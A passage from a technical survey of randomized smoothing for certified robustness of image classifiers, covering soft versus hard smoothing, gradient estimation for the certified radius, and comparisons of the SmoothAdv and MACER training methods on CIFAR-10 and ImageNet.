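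An averaged score also allows the confidence itself to be certified. The lemma behind the soft radius guarantees that z_A stays above a chosen threshold c for every perturbation shorter than σ(Φ⁻¹(z_A) − Φ⁻¹(c)). For example, an average of 0.95 cannot fall below 0.80 within 0.80σ. The same calculation with vote shares bounds only the fraction of noisy copies that favour the class. Kumar and colleagues use the bound on the averaged score as their baseline and improve on it with more information about the scores.

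Delattre and colleagues point out that a one-hot vote has the largest margin (the difference between the leading score and the runner-up) a probability vector can have, while the softmax compresses the differences between classes. This compression reduces the certified radius most when the network prefers the same class everywhere by a small amount, as in the third example. As with the constant scores of 0.8 and 0.2 earlier, the formula has to hold for the worst-case network with the same average, whereas a vote share of 1 rules out any worse network. Soft smoothing can therefore certify too small a radius for a network that consistently predicts the same class with low confidence.

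The vote can also exaggerate small differences. If A's score is spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 over the noise, its variance is about 0.0008, but the votes are split in half and have a variance of 0.25, 300 times as large. Delattre and colleagues use this effect to argue for intermediate values of β, since a larger variance makes an average harder to estimate from samples.

### Why a trained network has no β of its own

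Since β only multiplies the logits in the softmax, a network with logits u at β = 16 has the same soft classifier as a network with logits 16u at β = 1. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by 16 turns the first network's logits into the second's. The largest logit stays the largest, so the right scale can't be determined from the network's predictions, and the hard smoothed classifier doesn't change. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every logit would also leave the hard smoothed classifier unchanged.

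Salman and colleagues treat an ordinary network as the case β = 1, because the usual training loss uses that softmax. But that loss doesn't fix the scale of the logits. The scale depends on training, which can often lower the loss further just by making correct predictions more confident. Two networks with identical decisions can therefore have quite different soft radii at β = 1. In the third example, doubling the logits raises the score from 0.60 to 0.69 and the radius from 0.25σ to 0.50σ, although every noisy copy keeps its label.

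A soft radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β and the network. At β = 1, differences between two networks' soft radii partly reflect differences in the size of their logits. The experiments in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* accordingly treat the temperature as a certification setting, like σ and the number of samples, and Delattre and colleagues choose it separately for each input.

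Raising β replaces one soft classifier with another, so it does not guarantee a larger radius for the same prediction either. The new classifier may predict a different class, as in the first example, or have a smaller radius, as in the second.

### Training one classifier and certifying the other

Many researchers train with the soft classifier and certify the hard one, as Salman and colleagues did. Zhai and colleagues trained their networks to enlarge the soft radius at β = 16, then certified the hard classifier with Cohen and colleagues' code. They preferred to certify the hard classifier because it gave larger radii in their measurements.

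The final certificate is valid however the network was trained, because the vote-based theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier. The approximation affects only how well the training objective matches the quantity that the researchers eventually report. Salman and colleagues derived their objective by starting from the hard classifier, replacing each vote with a softmax and noting that the two agree as β grows. They supported this step only with experiments and gave no theorem for finite β. They expected a larger β to make the objective more faithful but harder to optimise, and left open which effect would matter more.

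The floor on the vote share explains part of why the transfer works. Training that pushes z_A from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the guaranteed vote share from 0.80 to 0.98, whatever β is. For less confident inputs, the vote share can fall even as the averaged score rises. Suppose A initially scores 0.6 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the others, and an update to the network changes this to 0.99 on 55% and 0.49 on 45%. At β = 1, the averaged score rises from 0.52 to 0.765 and the soft radius from 0.05σ to 0.72σ. But the vote share falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and the hard radius from 0.25σ to 0.13σ.

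A sharper softmax reduces this risk without removing it. At β = 16 the soft radius still rises in this example, from 0.25σ to 0.54σ, because 45% of the copies now sit very close to a tie. At β = 100 it falls from 0.25σ to 0.15σ, in line with the hard radius. However, training at β = 100 is harder because the softmax is almost flat except near ties, which leaves the optimiser with little gradient.

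## Differentiating the radius with respect to the network's parameters

Training a network for a larger radius requires the gradient of the radius with respect to the network's parameters θ. Averaged softmax scores give a usable gradient, unlike vote counts, but the gradient is biased and contains factors that can reach the thousands.

### Why a vote count has no useful gradient

In most networks the true vote share changes smoothly with θ. For example, if a classifier with a single parameter θ outputs A whenever s + θ is positive, where s is standard normal noise, then A's vote share is Φ(θ). Its slope is φ(θ), about 0.35 at θ = 0.5, because raising θ moves the decision boundary across noise samples previously classified as B. Changing a deep network's parameters moves its decision boundary in the same way, but in many dimensions. The exceptions are networks whose top logits tie on a region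 of positive volume, where a tiny change in one bias can switch every vote in the region at once.

If the vote share is instead estimated from 16 noisy copies, raising θ by 0.001 in this example changes a vote only about 0.6% of the time. Otherwise the count stays the same, so the derivative of the estimate is zero for almost every draw of the noise. Zhai and colleagues note that the expected vote share is differentiable, but the average of 0s and 1s that a computer works with is not.

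Averaging more samples does not help when every sampled gradient is zero. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that the variance between samples is then also zero. Low variance would therefore be a misleading sign that the gradient is reliable.

*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) shows that when a function has jumps, the gradient of its average is the average of the per-sample gradients plus an integral over the surfaces where the jumps occur. For votes, the per-sample gradients are zero, so the surface integral is the whole gradient. The paper's method estimates that integral by drawing extra samples on the surfaces, which it assumes are flat. The decision boundary of a deep network is not flat, and sampling from it would be a hard problem in itself.

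Software gives no warning of the missing term. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives the example of maximising −θ²/2 plus the average, over standard normal s, of a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 where s + θ reaches zero. Differentiating each sample gives −θ, so an optimiser settles at θ = 0, although the true maximum is near 0.37. Likewise, a network trained on a classification loss plus a vote-based radius would in effect learn from the classification loss alone.

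The pathwise gradient is the average of the gradients computed for each noise sample. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes it as the recommended default for continuous noise, because it is unbiased, usually has low variance and works well with a single sample. The same paper proves that no exact equivalent works for every differentiable function of common discrete variables, so researchers accept bias, high variance or extra computation. Soft smoothing avoids this problem by averaging softmax outputs instead of hard class predictions, which changes the classifier.

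### The gradient of the soft radius

The estimate ẑ_c is the average of q_c(x + ε_j) over k draws of the noise, ε_1 to ε_k. The noise does not depend on θ, so the gradient of ẑ_c is the average of the k individual gradients, and its expected value is the gradient of z_c. This requires q_c to be continuous in θ, but the kinks that common activation functions produce do not affect the result.

Replacing the true scores in the two-score radius with these averages gives the estimate R̂. Since the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the chain rule gives

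∇R̂ = (σ/2) [∇ẑ_A/φ(Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A)) − ∇ẑ_B/φ(Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B))].

The gradients of the scores come from the softmax. On a single noisy copy,

∇q_c = β q_c (∇u_c − Σ q_j ∇u_j),

where the sum runs over all classes, and backpropagation supplies the gradients of the logits u_j.

Each step of Zhai and colleagues' training algorithm draws k noisy copies of every image in a batch and runs the network on all of them. It then averages the softmax outputs for each image and checks whether the true class has the highest average. If so, it finds the runner-up and computes the gap Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B). The backward pass multiplies the gradient of each average by its factor 1/φ, divides it equally among the k copies and backpropagates each share through the softmax to the parameters. The choice of runner-up stays fixed during this pass. An image that the soft classifier gets wrong has a radius of zero and contributes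 nothing to this gradient, however close it is to being right.

For example, with two classes, σ = 0.5 and β = 1, A's logit might exceed B's by 3, 2, 1 and −1 on four noisy copies. The scores of A are then 0.953, 0.881, 0.731 and 0.269. Their average is 0.708, so R̂ is 0.27 and the factor 1/φ is 2.9. The derivatives of R̂ with respect to the four logit gaps are 0.016, 0.038, 0.072 and 0.072. The derivative is the same for the copy that A narrowly wins and the one it narrowly loses, and is more than four times as large as for the copy that A wins by 3 logits.

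This weighting lets the soft gradient recover the missing surface integral. With two classes and a logit gap m, the derivative of A's score with respect to m is βq_A(1 − q_A). This derivative is a bump centred on the decision boundary, with area 1 and width proportional to 1/β. The soft gradient is therefore an average over a thin layer around the boundary, and the layer shrinks to the boundary as β grows.

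A thin layer is hard to hit with few samples. Suppose m is normally distributed over the noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Roughly 96% of the bump's area lies where |βm| is below 4. At β = 16, about 12% of the noisy copies fall in that range, so 16 copies all miss it 13% of the time. At β = 100, only 2% fall in it, and all 16 miss it 73% of the time. The few copies that hit the layer give very large gradients, which offset the many near-zero ones only on average.

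Suh and colleagues call this effect empirical bias. They replace a jump with a steep ramp of width ν and show that the variance of the pathwise gradient grows in proportion to 1/ν, but a small set of samples typically contains only zeros and so has no variance. The gradient is therefore unbiased but looks biased at practical sample sizes. For the softmax, 1/β corresponds to ν.

### Large factors and the hinge

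The factor 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) is about 2.5 at p = 0.5, 37.5 at p = 0.99 and 2,500 at p = 0.9999. It is symmetric around p = 0.5, so a runner-up class with an average score of 0.0001 also has a factor of 2,500. Sun and colleagues note the same steepness in the vote-based radius, whose slope in p_A exceeds 1,000σ near p_A = 1. Zhai and colleagues report that maximising the soft radius directly makes gradients explode, which they attribute to this factor.

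Zhai and colleagues address this with a hinge loss. If ξ is the gap Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B), then R̂ = σξ/2, and the robustness term of the training loss is proportional to max(γ − ξ, 0). This term falls as the gap widens and is zero once the gap reaches γ, so images beyond that point no longer contribute to it. They use γ = 8, so the term stops encouraging larger radii at 4σ. This is just above 3.8σ, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify, so the hinge hardly limits the radii they report.

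Proposition 1 of their paper states that the derivative of min(ξ, γ) with respect to each of the two scores is bounded. The proof considers only gaps of at most γ, because the derivative is zero for larger gaps. The runner-up's score is at most one half, so Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B) is at most zero and Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A) is at most γ. With K classes, ẑ_A therefore lies between 1/K and Φ(γ), and ẑ_B is at least (1 − Φ(γ))/(K − 1). The slope of Φ⁻¹ is continuous on these ranges, so it has a maximum there.

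The proposition gives no value for the bound. With γ = 8, the proof allows a factor as large as 1/φ(8), about 2 × 10¹⁴, but the true maximum is much smaller. Since ẑ_B is at most 1 − ẑ_A, the gap is at least 2Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A). The gap is at most γ while the hinge is active, so Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A) is at most γ/2 = 4. The factor for the leading class is then at most 1/φ(4) ≈ 7,500, and with two classes it reaches this value just before the hinge sets the gradient to zero. The runner-up's factor can be larger when the remaining probability is spread over many classes, up to about 22,000 with ten classes and 270,000 with 1,000. Factors of this size would be a serious problem if they reached the parameters without being reduced.

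### How the softmax offsets the factor

They do not, because the gradient of the softmax shrinks as the factor grows. The calculation that follows is not in the paper by Zhai and colleagues, but it needs only the softmax formula. On one noisy copy, the gradient of q_A can be rewritten as βq_A times the sum of q_j(∇u_A − ∇u_j) over the other classes. If no difference between two logit gradients is longer than G on any of the copies, then ∇q_A has length at most βG q_A(1 − q_A). The function q(1 − q) is concave, so its average over the copies is at most ẑ_A(1 − ẑ_A). Hence

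‖∇ẑ_A‖/φ(Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A)) ≤ βG ẑ_A(1 − ẑ_A)/φ(Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A)).

The table shows how the two parts of the right-hand side nearly cancel:

| Average score p | 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) | p(1 − p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 37.5 | 0.0099 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 297 | 0.0010 | 0.30 |
| 0.9999 | 2,500 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 0.99997 | 7,500 | 0.00003 | 0.24 |

For a score p close to 1, the product is roughly 1/Φ⁻¹(p), and it never exceeds 0.63. The same bound holds for the runner-up's score, so the gradient of R̂ has length at most 0.63σβG for any number of classes, with or without a hinge, and is moderate if the logits' gradients are.

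In exact arithmetic, then, Φ⁻¹ alone cannot make the parameter gradient explode. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to exactly 1, where Φ⁻¹ and its slope are infinite. With two classes and β = 16, a lead of 1.1 logits on every copy is enough to cause this rounding. The hinge excludes such images from the reward, but automatic differentiation may still multiply zero by infinity and return an undefined value, so an implementation should drop these images before the backward pass.

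The factor also determines how training effort is divided between images. The usual classification loss, −log ẑ_A, has gradient −∇ẑ_A/ẑ_A, which fades as the score approaches 1. With two classes and the same β in both terms, the gradient of the radius is σẑ_A/φ(Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A)) times as large. The ratio is 1.25σ at a score of 0.5 and about 2,500σ at 0.9999. Training on the radius therefore continues to put effort into images that the network already handles almost perfectly, even when the gradient of the classification loss is close to zero.

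Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in other certified training methods. For networks trained at σ = 0.5, they compared the length of the parameter gradient on easy images (p_A above one half) and hard images (p_A below one half). Under ordinary training with noisy images, the gradients on easy images were 0.45 times as long as those on hard images. Under CAT-RS, a 2023 method that applies different losses to easy and hard images, they were 4.28 times as long. None of the methods compared maximises the soft radius, so these results are only indirect evidence about training on the radius itself.

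### Bias from a finite number of copies

Each ẑ_c is an unbiased estimate of z_c, but R̂ is a biased estimate of the radius because Φ⁻¹ is not linear. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) explains that, by Jensen's inequality, applying any strictly convex or concave function to a noisy average gives a biased result, and that more samples in an outer average do not remove the bias. Here the outer average runs over training images, so only a larger k, not a larger batch, reduces the bias.

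Φ⁻¹ is convex above one half and concave below it. Sampling noise therefore tends to raise Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A) when the leader's score is above one half and to lower Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B), and both effects inflate the estimated radius. Selecting the runner-up from noisy averages has the opposite effect on the radius, because the largest of several such averages tends to be too high.

A second-order Taylor expansion gives the size of the bias. Write t = Φ⁻¹(z_c), and let v_c be the variance of the score q_c from one noisy copy to the next. Then

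E[Φ⁻¹(ẑ_c)] ≈ Φ⁻¹(z_c) + (v_c/2k) · t/φ(t)².

Suppose there are two classes and A scores 0.82 on half of the noisy copies and 0.98 on the other half. The averaged score is 0.9, the variance is 0.0064 and the true radius is 1.28σ. With k = 16, the formula gives a bias of 0.008σ, which is negligible. With k = 2, the number that Zhai and colleagues used on ImageNet, it gives 0.067σ, but the expansion is inaccurate for so few samples and the exact bias is 0.10σ. Scores nearer to 1 increase the bias, since 1/φ(t)² grows very fast.

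The gradient of R̂ is also biased, because its expected value is the gradient of E[R̂] rather than of the true radius. Training with k copies therefore optimises a slightly wrong objective, the average radius estimated from k copies. *Biased Stochastic First-Order Methods for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2020) makes the same observation about nested problems in general. Under the expansion, this objective equals the true radius plus a term that grows with the variance of the scores, so a small k slightly favours networks whose scores differ between copies. The classification loss, by contrast, penalises this variance, though much more weakly at high scores, because the logarithm is concave and −log ẑ_A is too high by about v_A/(2kz_A²) on average.

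He and Kasiviswanathan (2023), in *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization*, propose a cheap correction. They evaluate the nonlinear function h on the averages of two independent batches, a and b, and on their combined average, and then take

2h((a + b)/2) − (h(a) + h(b))/2.

This cancels the second-order term, so the bias shrinks with the square of the batch size rather than in proportion to it. In the k = 2 example with one copy in each batch, it removes the bias entirely because the two scores are equally likely. For general nonconvex problems, it lowers the number of samples needed to reduce the gradient's norm to e from the order of e⁻⁶ to e⁻⁴·⁵. Unbiased gradients need on the order of e⁻⁴. The proof assumes bounded derivatives, which Φ⁻¹ has only if the scores stay away from 0 and 1.

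In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, more copies usually gave better networks. The bias does not affect the validity of the final certificate, which does not depend on how the network was trained.

### Gradients with respect to the input

To attack smoothed classifiers, Salman and colleagues needed a related gradient, taken with respect to the image instead of the parameters. One of the two estimators they compared, the plug-in estimator, averages the softmax scores of m noisy copies, takes the negative logarithm and differentiates the result. They note that it is biased but converges to the true gradient as m grows. With m = 1, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. It became stronger as m rose, with no noticeable gain beyond 128.

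The bias probably did little harm here. The logarithm divides the gradient of ẑ_A by ẑ_A, which changes the length of the estimate but not its direction, and an attack with steps of fixed length uses only the direction. With more than two classes, the gradient of the two-score radius has different factors for the leader and the runner-up, so errors in those factors also change its direction.

The alternative is the Stein estimator, based on the identity that also underlies the proof of the certified radius:

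∇_x z_c(x) = E[(ε/σ²) q_c(x + ε)].

This estimator multiplies each noise vector by the network's score for the corresponding noisy copy and averages the products. It is unbiased and needs no backward pass, which saves time and memory. It also works when q_c is a vote of 0 or 1, so it can attack the hard smoothed classifier directly. However, the attack was quite weak in tests by Salman and colleagues, who suspected that the estimator's variance was too high.

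A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates. With σ = 0.5 and scores near 0.9, a single term of the average has a length of about 100, while the true gradient at an average score of 0.9 has a length of at most 0.35. It would take about 80,000 noisy copies to reduce the noise to that size. Suh and colleagues prove a matching result for the same kind of estimator, with a variance bound proportional to the dimension divided by σ². They also describe the standard remedy, which is to subtract a fixed baseline from the score. If the scores have a variance of 0.0064, subtracting their mean reduces the number of copies needed from 80,000 to about 640. For votes with a share of 0.9, about 9,000 copies would still be needed. Salman and colleagues' formula has no baseline.

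Pathwise gradients usually have lower variance than Stein-type estimators, according to *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), but they can be biased where the function is discontinuous. Choosing between soft and hard scores involves the same trade-off between bias and variance.

The Stein estimator handles votes, but it does not directly provide a way to train on the vote-based radius without a softmax. Stein's identity relies on x entering the average only through the density of the noisy copies. The parameters θ usually enter only through the network's output, so the density has no derivative in θ and the identity does not apply. The exception is a parameter that shifts the image itself, such as a learned offset added to every input.

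In the robotics problems that Suh and colleagues study, noise is added to the controller's actions. The controller's parameters move the centre of that noise, so this type of estimator applies. To use it for a classifier's weights, one could add Gaussian noise to the weights as well. But this would smooth a different function, and the estimator's variance would grow with the number of weights, which is in the millions for networks used on ImageNet.

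Another option is to draw each label at random from the softmax probabilities, which makes the distribution of votes depend on θ. Averaging the gradient of log q_A over the copies labelled A, and counting the other copies as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of ∇z_A. But on average this equals the soft gradient, and the random labels add noise without reducing computation. Differentiating the averaged scores directly is simpler. It also allows gradient ascent on σ for each input, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives this differentiability as a main reason to switch from hard to soft smoothing.

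## Training a network to enlarge its certified radius

Two training methods use the gradients of the averaged scores to enlarge the certified radius. SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, uses the gradient with respect to the image to find perturbations that the network then learns to resist. MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to enlarge the radius directly. Researchers still compare new training methods with both.

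### SmoothAdv: training on attacked images

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs each training image so as to raise the network's loss, then updates the parameters on the perturbed image. SmoothAdv attacks the soft smoothed classifier instead of the network. For an image x of class y, it looks for the input x̂ that maximises

−log E[q_y(x′ + ε)]

over all x′ within a chosen distance ρ of x.

The search starts at x, draws m noise vectors and takes T gradient steps. After each step, it moves the point back to within ρ of x if necessary. Training then adds the same noise vectors to the final point, x̂, and updates the network on these noisy copies with the ordinary classification loss. Salman and colleagues reuse the noise vectors because they expect this to stabilise the search.

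The attack has to average the softmax scores over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker compares two perturbations. The first gives the true class a score of 0.9 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.0001 on the other 10%. The second gives it 0.4 on every copy. The average of the individual losses is 1.02 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so an attacker who maximises this average picks the first. But the first has an average score of 0.81, so the smoothed classifier still returns the right class, while the second has an average score of 0.4, which changes the answer. The loss of the average score is 0.21 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so an attacker who maximises this loss picks the second.

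The order of averaging and taking the loss matters less in training than in the attack. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the losses is an upper bound on the loss of the average. Training minimises this bound, which limits how large the loss of the average can be. An attack that maximises the bound may leave the loss of the average unchanged. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why training on noisy copies one at a time helps the smoothed classifier. SmoothAdv takes the logarithm of the average in its attack and averages the logarithms in its parameter update.

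On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 61% to 73% at radius 0.25 and from 4% to 16% at radius 2.25, compared with the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. Each figure is for the best network at that radius from a large grid of settings. A larger ρ lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones, and more noise vectors tend to help. Adversarial training of the base classifier alone gave noticeably smaller certified radii. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images raised certified accuracy from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25, but made almost no difference from radius 1.0 onwards.

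The drawback is the amount of computation. With m = 8 and T = 10, the attack needs 80 forward and backward passes per image, and the update needs 8 more.

### MACER's loss, term by term

MACER, a method by Zhai and colleagues, removes the attack and puts the certified radius in the loss. It starts from the certified error at a target radius r. An image counts as an error if the smoothed classifier gets it wrong, or gets it right with a certified radius below r. These cases are mutually exclusive, so the certified error is the sum of a classification error and a robustness error, each equal to 0 or 1. Neither has a useful gradient, so MACER replaces each with an upper bound that does.

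For the classification error, it uses −log ẑ_y, the cross-entropy of the averaged score of the true class. For the robustness error, it uses

λ max(r + r′ − R̂, 0),

where R̂ is the soft radius estimated from k noisy copies, r′ is a positive margin and λ is at least 1/r′. If R̂ is below r, the bracket exceeds r′ and the whole term exceeds 1, as an upper bound on the robustness error must. The term applies only to images that the soft classifier gets right. For a misclassified image, a larger radius would only protect the wrong answer.

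Since R̂ = σξ/2, where ξ is the gap Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B), the loss for a correctly classified image becomes

−log ẑ_y + (λσ/2) max(γ − ξ, 0),

with γ = 2(r + r′)/σ. For a misclassified image only the logarithm remains. The implementation sets γ and λ directly, so r and r′ never appear in it.

On CIFAR-10, training used k = 16, β = 16 and γ = 8 and ran for 440 epochs (passes through the training set). The weight λ was 12 at σ = 0.25 and 4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0, λ started at 0 and rose to 12 after the learning rate dropped. On ImageNet, where memory and time are tighter, k was only 2 and training ran for 120 epochs.

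At σ = 0.25, the factor λσ/2 is 1.5. An image with averaged scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has ξ = 2.56, so its robustness term is 1.5 × 5.44 ≈ 8.2, while its cross-entropy is only 0.11. The robustness term reaches zero when ξ = 8, which requires scores of about 0.99997 and 0.00003.

The loss can also rise when the network classifies one more image correctly, because the robustness term switches on at its highest value, 1.5 × 8 = 12, as the true class overtakes its rival. This jump does not affect the gradient, since each step treats the set of correctly classified images as fixed, but it makes the loss an unreliable measure of progress.

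### Does the loss bound the certified error?

Zhai and colleagues state that their loss is at least as large as the certified error for every image. If so, a small average loss would guarantee a small certified error on the training images.

With σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8, r + r′ equals 1.0 and r′ must be at least 1/12, so the robustness term covers every target radius up to about 0.92. This is nearly the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 votes at this σ.

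The cross-entropy is not always an upper bound on the classification error. A misclassified image counts as an error of 1, but with natural logarithms its loss can be as low as −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The bound fails for any misclassified image whose true class scores above 1/e ≈ 0.37. Because the true class of a misclassified image never scores above one half, dividing the whole loss by ln 2 restores the bound without changing which parameters minimise the loss. An average loss of 0.1 before the division then limits the certified error to about 14%, instead of 10%.

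β creates a less obvious gap. Zhai and colleagues found that a large β made training unstable unless they applied it only to the robustness term, but then the cross-entropy and robustness terms describe different soft classifiers. For the first network in the earlier table of disagreements, if the true class is B, cross-entropy with β = 1 gives B an averaged score of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41. At β = 16 the soft classifier returns A, so the robustness term is zero. The total loss is therefore 0.41, even though the hard classifier and the soft classifier at β = 16 are both wrong. Dividing by ln 2 raises the loss only to 0.59, which is still below the classification error of 1.

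Even with a single β, the bound applies to the soft classifier, while the published certificates are for the hard one. The vote share satisfies p_A ≥ 2z_A − 1, so a large enough soft radius still guarantees some hard radius. With two classes, a soft radius of 2σ means an averaged score of 0.977, which implies a vote share of at least 0.954 and a hard radius of at least 1.69σ. A soft radius below 0.67σ guarantees no hard radius.

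The certificates do not depend on this bound, but without it the loss is a heuristic, and the case for it rests on experiments.

### The results of 2020

Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with networks of the same 110-layer architecture that Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues had released. These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.25, all for the hard smoothed classifier, with training times that they measured on a single graphics processor:

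| Training | Hours | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 1.3 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 |
| SmoothAdv | 82.9 | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 |
| MACER, 150 epochs | 21.0 | 76% | 67% | 57% | 42% | 0.531 |
| MACER, 440 epochs | 61.6 | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 |

MACER had the highest ACR, but SmoothAdv certified more images at radius 0.75. The pattern was stronger at σ = 0.5, where MACER classified 66% of unperturbed images correctly against SmoothAdv's 50%, but certified 12% at radius 1.75 against 23%. The ACRs there were 0.726 for MACER and 0.709 for SmoothAdv. At σ = 1.0 their ACRs were almost equal, at 0.792 and 0.787. Zhai and colleagues chose the SmoothAdv network with the highest ACR at each σ from the hundreds that its inventors released.

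An epoch of MACER took 16 times as long as an epoch of noise training, as expected with k = 16. An epoch of SmoothAdv took four times as long as an epoch of MACER. But MACER ran for almost three times as many epochs as SmoothAdv, so its full run took only a quarter less time. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, MACER reached an ACR of 0.544 in 118 hours, and SmoothAdv reached 0.528 in 193 hours.

The same paper gives early evidence that ACR can be misleading. On MNIST (handwritten digits) at σ = 1.0, MACER had a higher ACR than noise training, 1.520 against 1.417. But its certified accuracy was lower at every radius up to 1.0, and it classified 89% of unperturbed digits correctly, against 95% for noise training. Its ACR was higher because it had higher certified accuracy at radii beyond 1.25.

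### Which settings mattered

Zhai and colleagues also varied one setting at a time on CIFAR-10. Setting λ to zero removes the radius from the loss and leaves only the cross-entropy of the averaged scores. At σ = 0.25 the ACR was then 0.488, so about half of MACER's gain over noise training came from averaging 16 copies and training for longer. At σ = 0.5 the ACR was 0.515, compared with 0.491 for noise training and 0.726 for MACER, so the radius term accounted for about nine tenths of the gain. Raising λ from 0 to 16 at σ = 0.25 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 82% to 78% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 32% to 46%.

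ACR increased with the number of noisy copies, k. At σ = 0.25, it rose from 0.448 with k = 1 to 0.519 with k = 2 and 0.556 with k = 16. At σ = 0.5, training with k = 1 gave an ACR of only 0.306, well below that of noise training, and the network classified only 36% of unperturbed images correctly. With k = 16, ACR was 0.712. With k = 1, the estimated radius depends on one softmax output, so it mostly measures how confident the network is about a single noisy image.

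The effect of β on ACR was smaller over most of the range:

| β | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.513 | 0.534 | 0.549 | 0.541 | 0.556 | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.696 | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.579 |

The differences between β = 2 and β = 32 are about as large as the irregularities in the other experiments, such as k = 2 doing slightly better than k = 4 at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 60% at β = 16 to 45% at β = 64. Salman and colleagues expected a sharper softmax to match the hard classifier more closely but make optimisation harder. The closer match brought little benefit beyond β = 2, and the harder optimisation became a serious problem only at the top of the range.

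With the cap γ set to 2, the loss stops encouraging a larger radius for an image once that radius reaches σ, and the average certified radius (ACR) at σ = 0.25 was 0.455. ACR rose to 0.556 at γ = 8 and was slightly lower at every value above that.

### Reruns, and a combination of the two methods

Later groups could not reproduce MACER's lead. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, trained it again with the published settings. Sun and colleagues compared it with five other training methods in their paper on ACR, using released networks where they existed and retraining the rest. The ACR figures on CIFAR-10 were:

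| Method and σ | 2020 paper | 2023 rerun | 2024 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, 0.25 | 0.538 | 0.541 | 0.544 |
| MACER, 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| SmoothAdv, 0.5 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.684 |
| MACER, 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.682 | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv, 1.0 | 0.787 | 0.758 | 0.790 |
| MACER, 1.0 | 0.792 | 0.768 | 0.760 |

In both later studies, MACER fell short of its 2020 figures by 0.02 to 0.05, and the two studies agree to within about 0.01. SmoothAdv did better than MACER in five of the six later comparisons. The 2020 margins between the two methods were 0.005 to 0.018, so which method does better depends on who trains the networks.

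The gap was far larger on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.438 for MACER at σ = 0.25, against the original 0.544, and 0.634 at σ = 1.0, against 1.008. Both figures are below those of plain noise training, which suggests that something went wrong in the rerun or MACER is fragile with only two noisy copies per image. Liu and colleagues also got unusually poor results for other methods at high noise. For SmoothMix, which trains on blends of clean and attacked images, they report an ACR of 0.626 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, while Sun and colleagues report 0.788. The CIFAR-10 reruns of MACER are better evidence because two groups agree on them.

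Liu and colleagues proposed a successor, AdvMacer, which runs the SmoothAdv attack and then applies the MACER loss at the attacked input x̂ instead of at x. The attack looks for the point near x where the true class has the lowest averaged score, so the score at x should be no lower than the score at x̂, and raising the score at x̂ raises a lower bound on the score at x. The loss adds almost no computation to SmoothAdv, because the attack has already done the computation for the noisy copies.

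With two attack steps and 150 epochs, AdvMacer reached an ACR of 0.554, 0.742 and 0.794 on CIFAR-10 at the three noise levels, better than MACER and SmoothAdv, the two methods it combines, in the same study. The improvement over SmoothAdv was 0.013, 0.007 and 0.036. Each figure comes from 500 test images, so only the 0.036 improvement is large enough to take seriously by itself. Training took 15.5 hours at the two lower noise levels and 8 hours at σ = 1.0, compared with 32.8 hours for MACER. On ImageNet, AdvMacer beat SmoothAdv by 0.018 to 0.036.

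Averaging the softmax outputs of several networks helped more. Three AdvMacer networks together reached 0.583 at σ = 0.25, but certification takes more computation as the number of networks grows.

### What ACR rewards in training

All these comparisons rank methods by ACR. Zhai and colleagues adopted it because accuracy curves that cross are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues defended it by arguing that a classifier needs high accuracy to have a large ACR, since misclassified images count as zero. The constant classifier described earlier is a counterexample.

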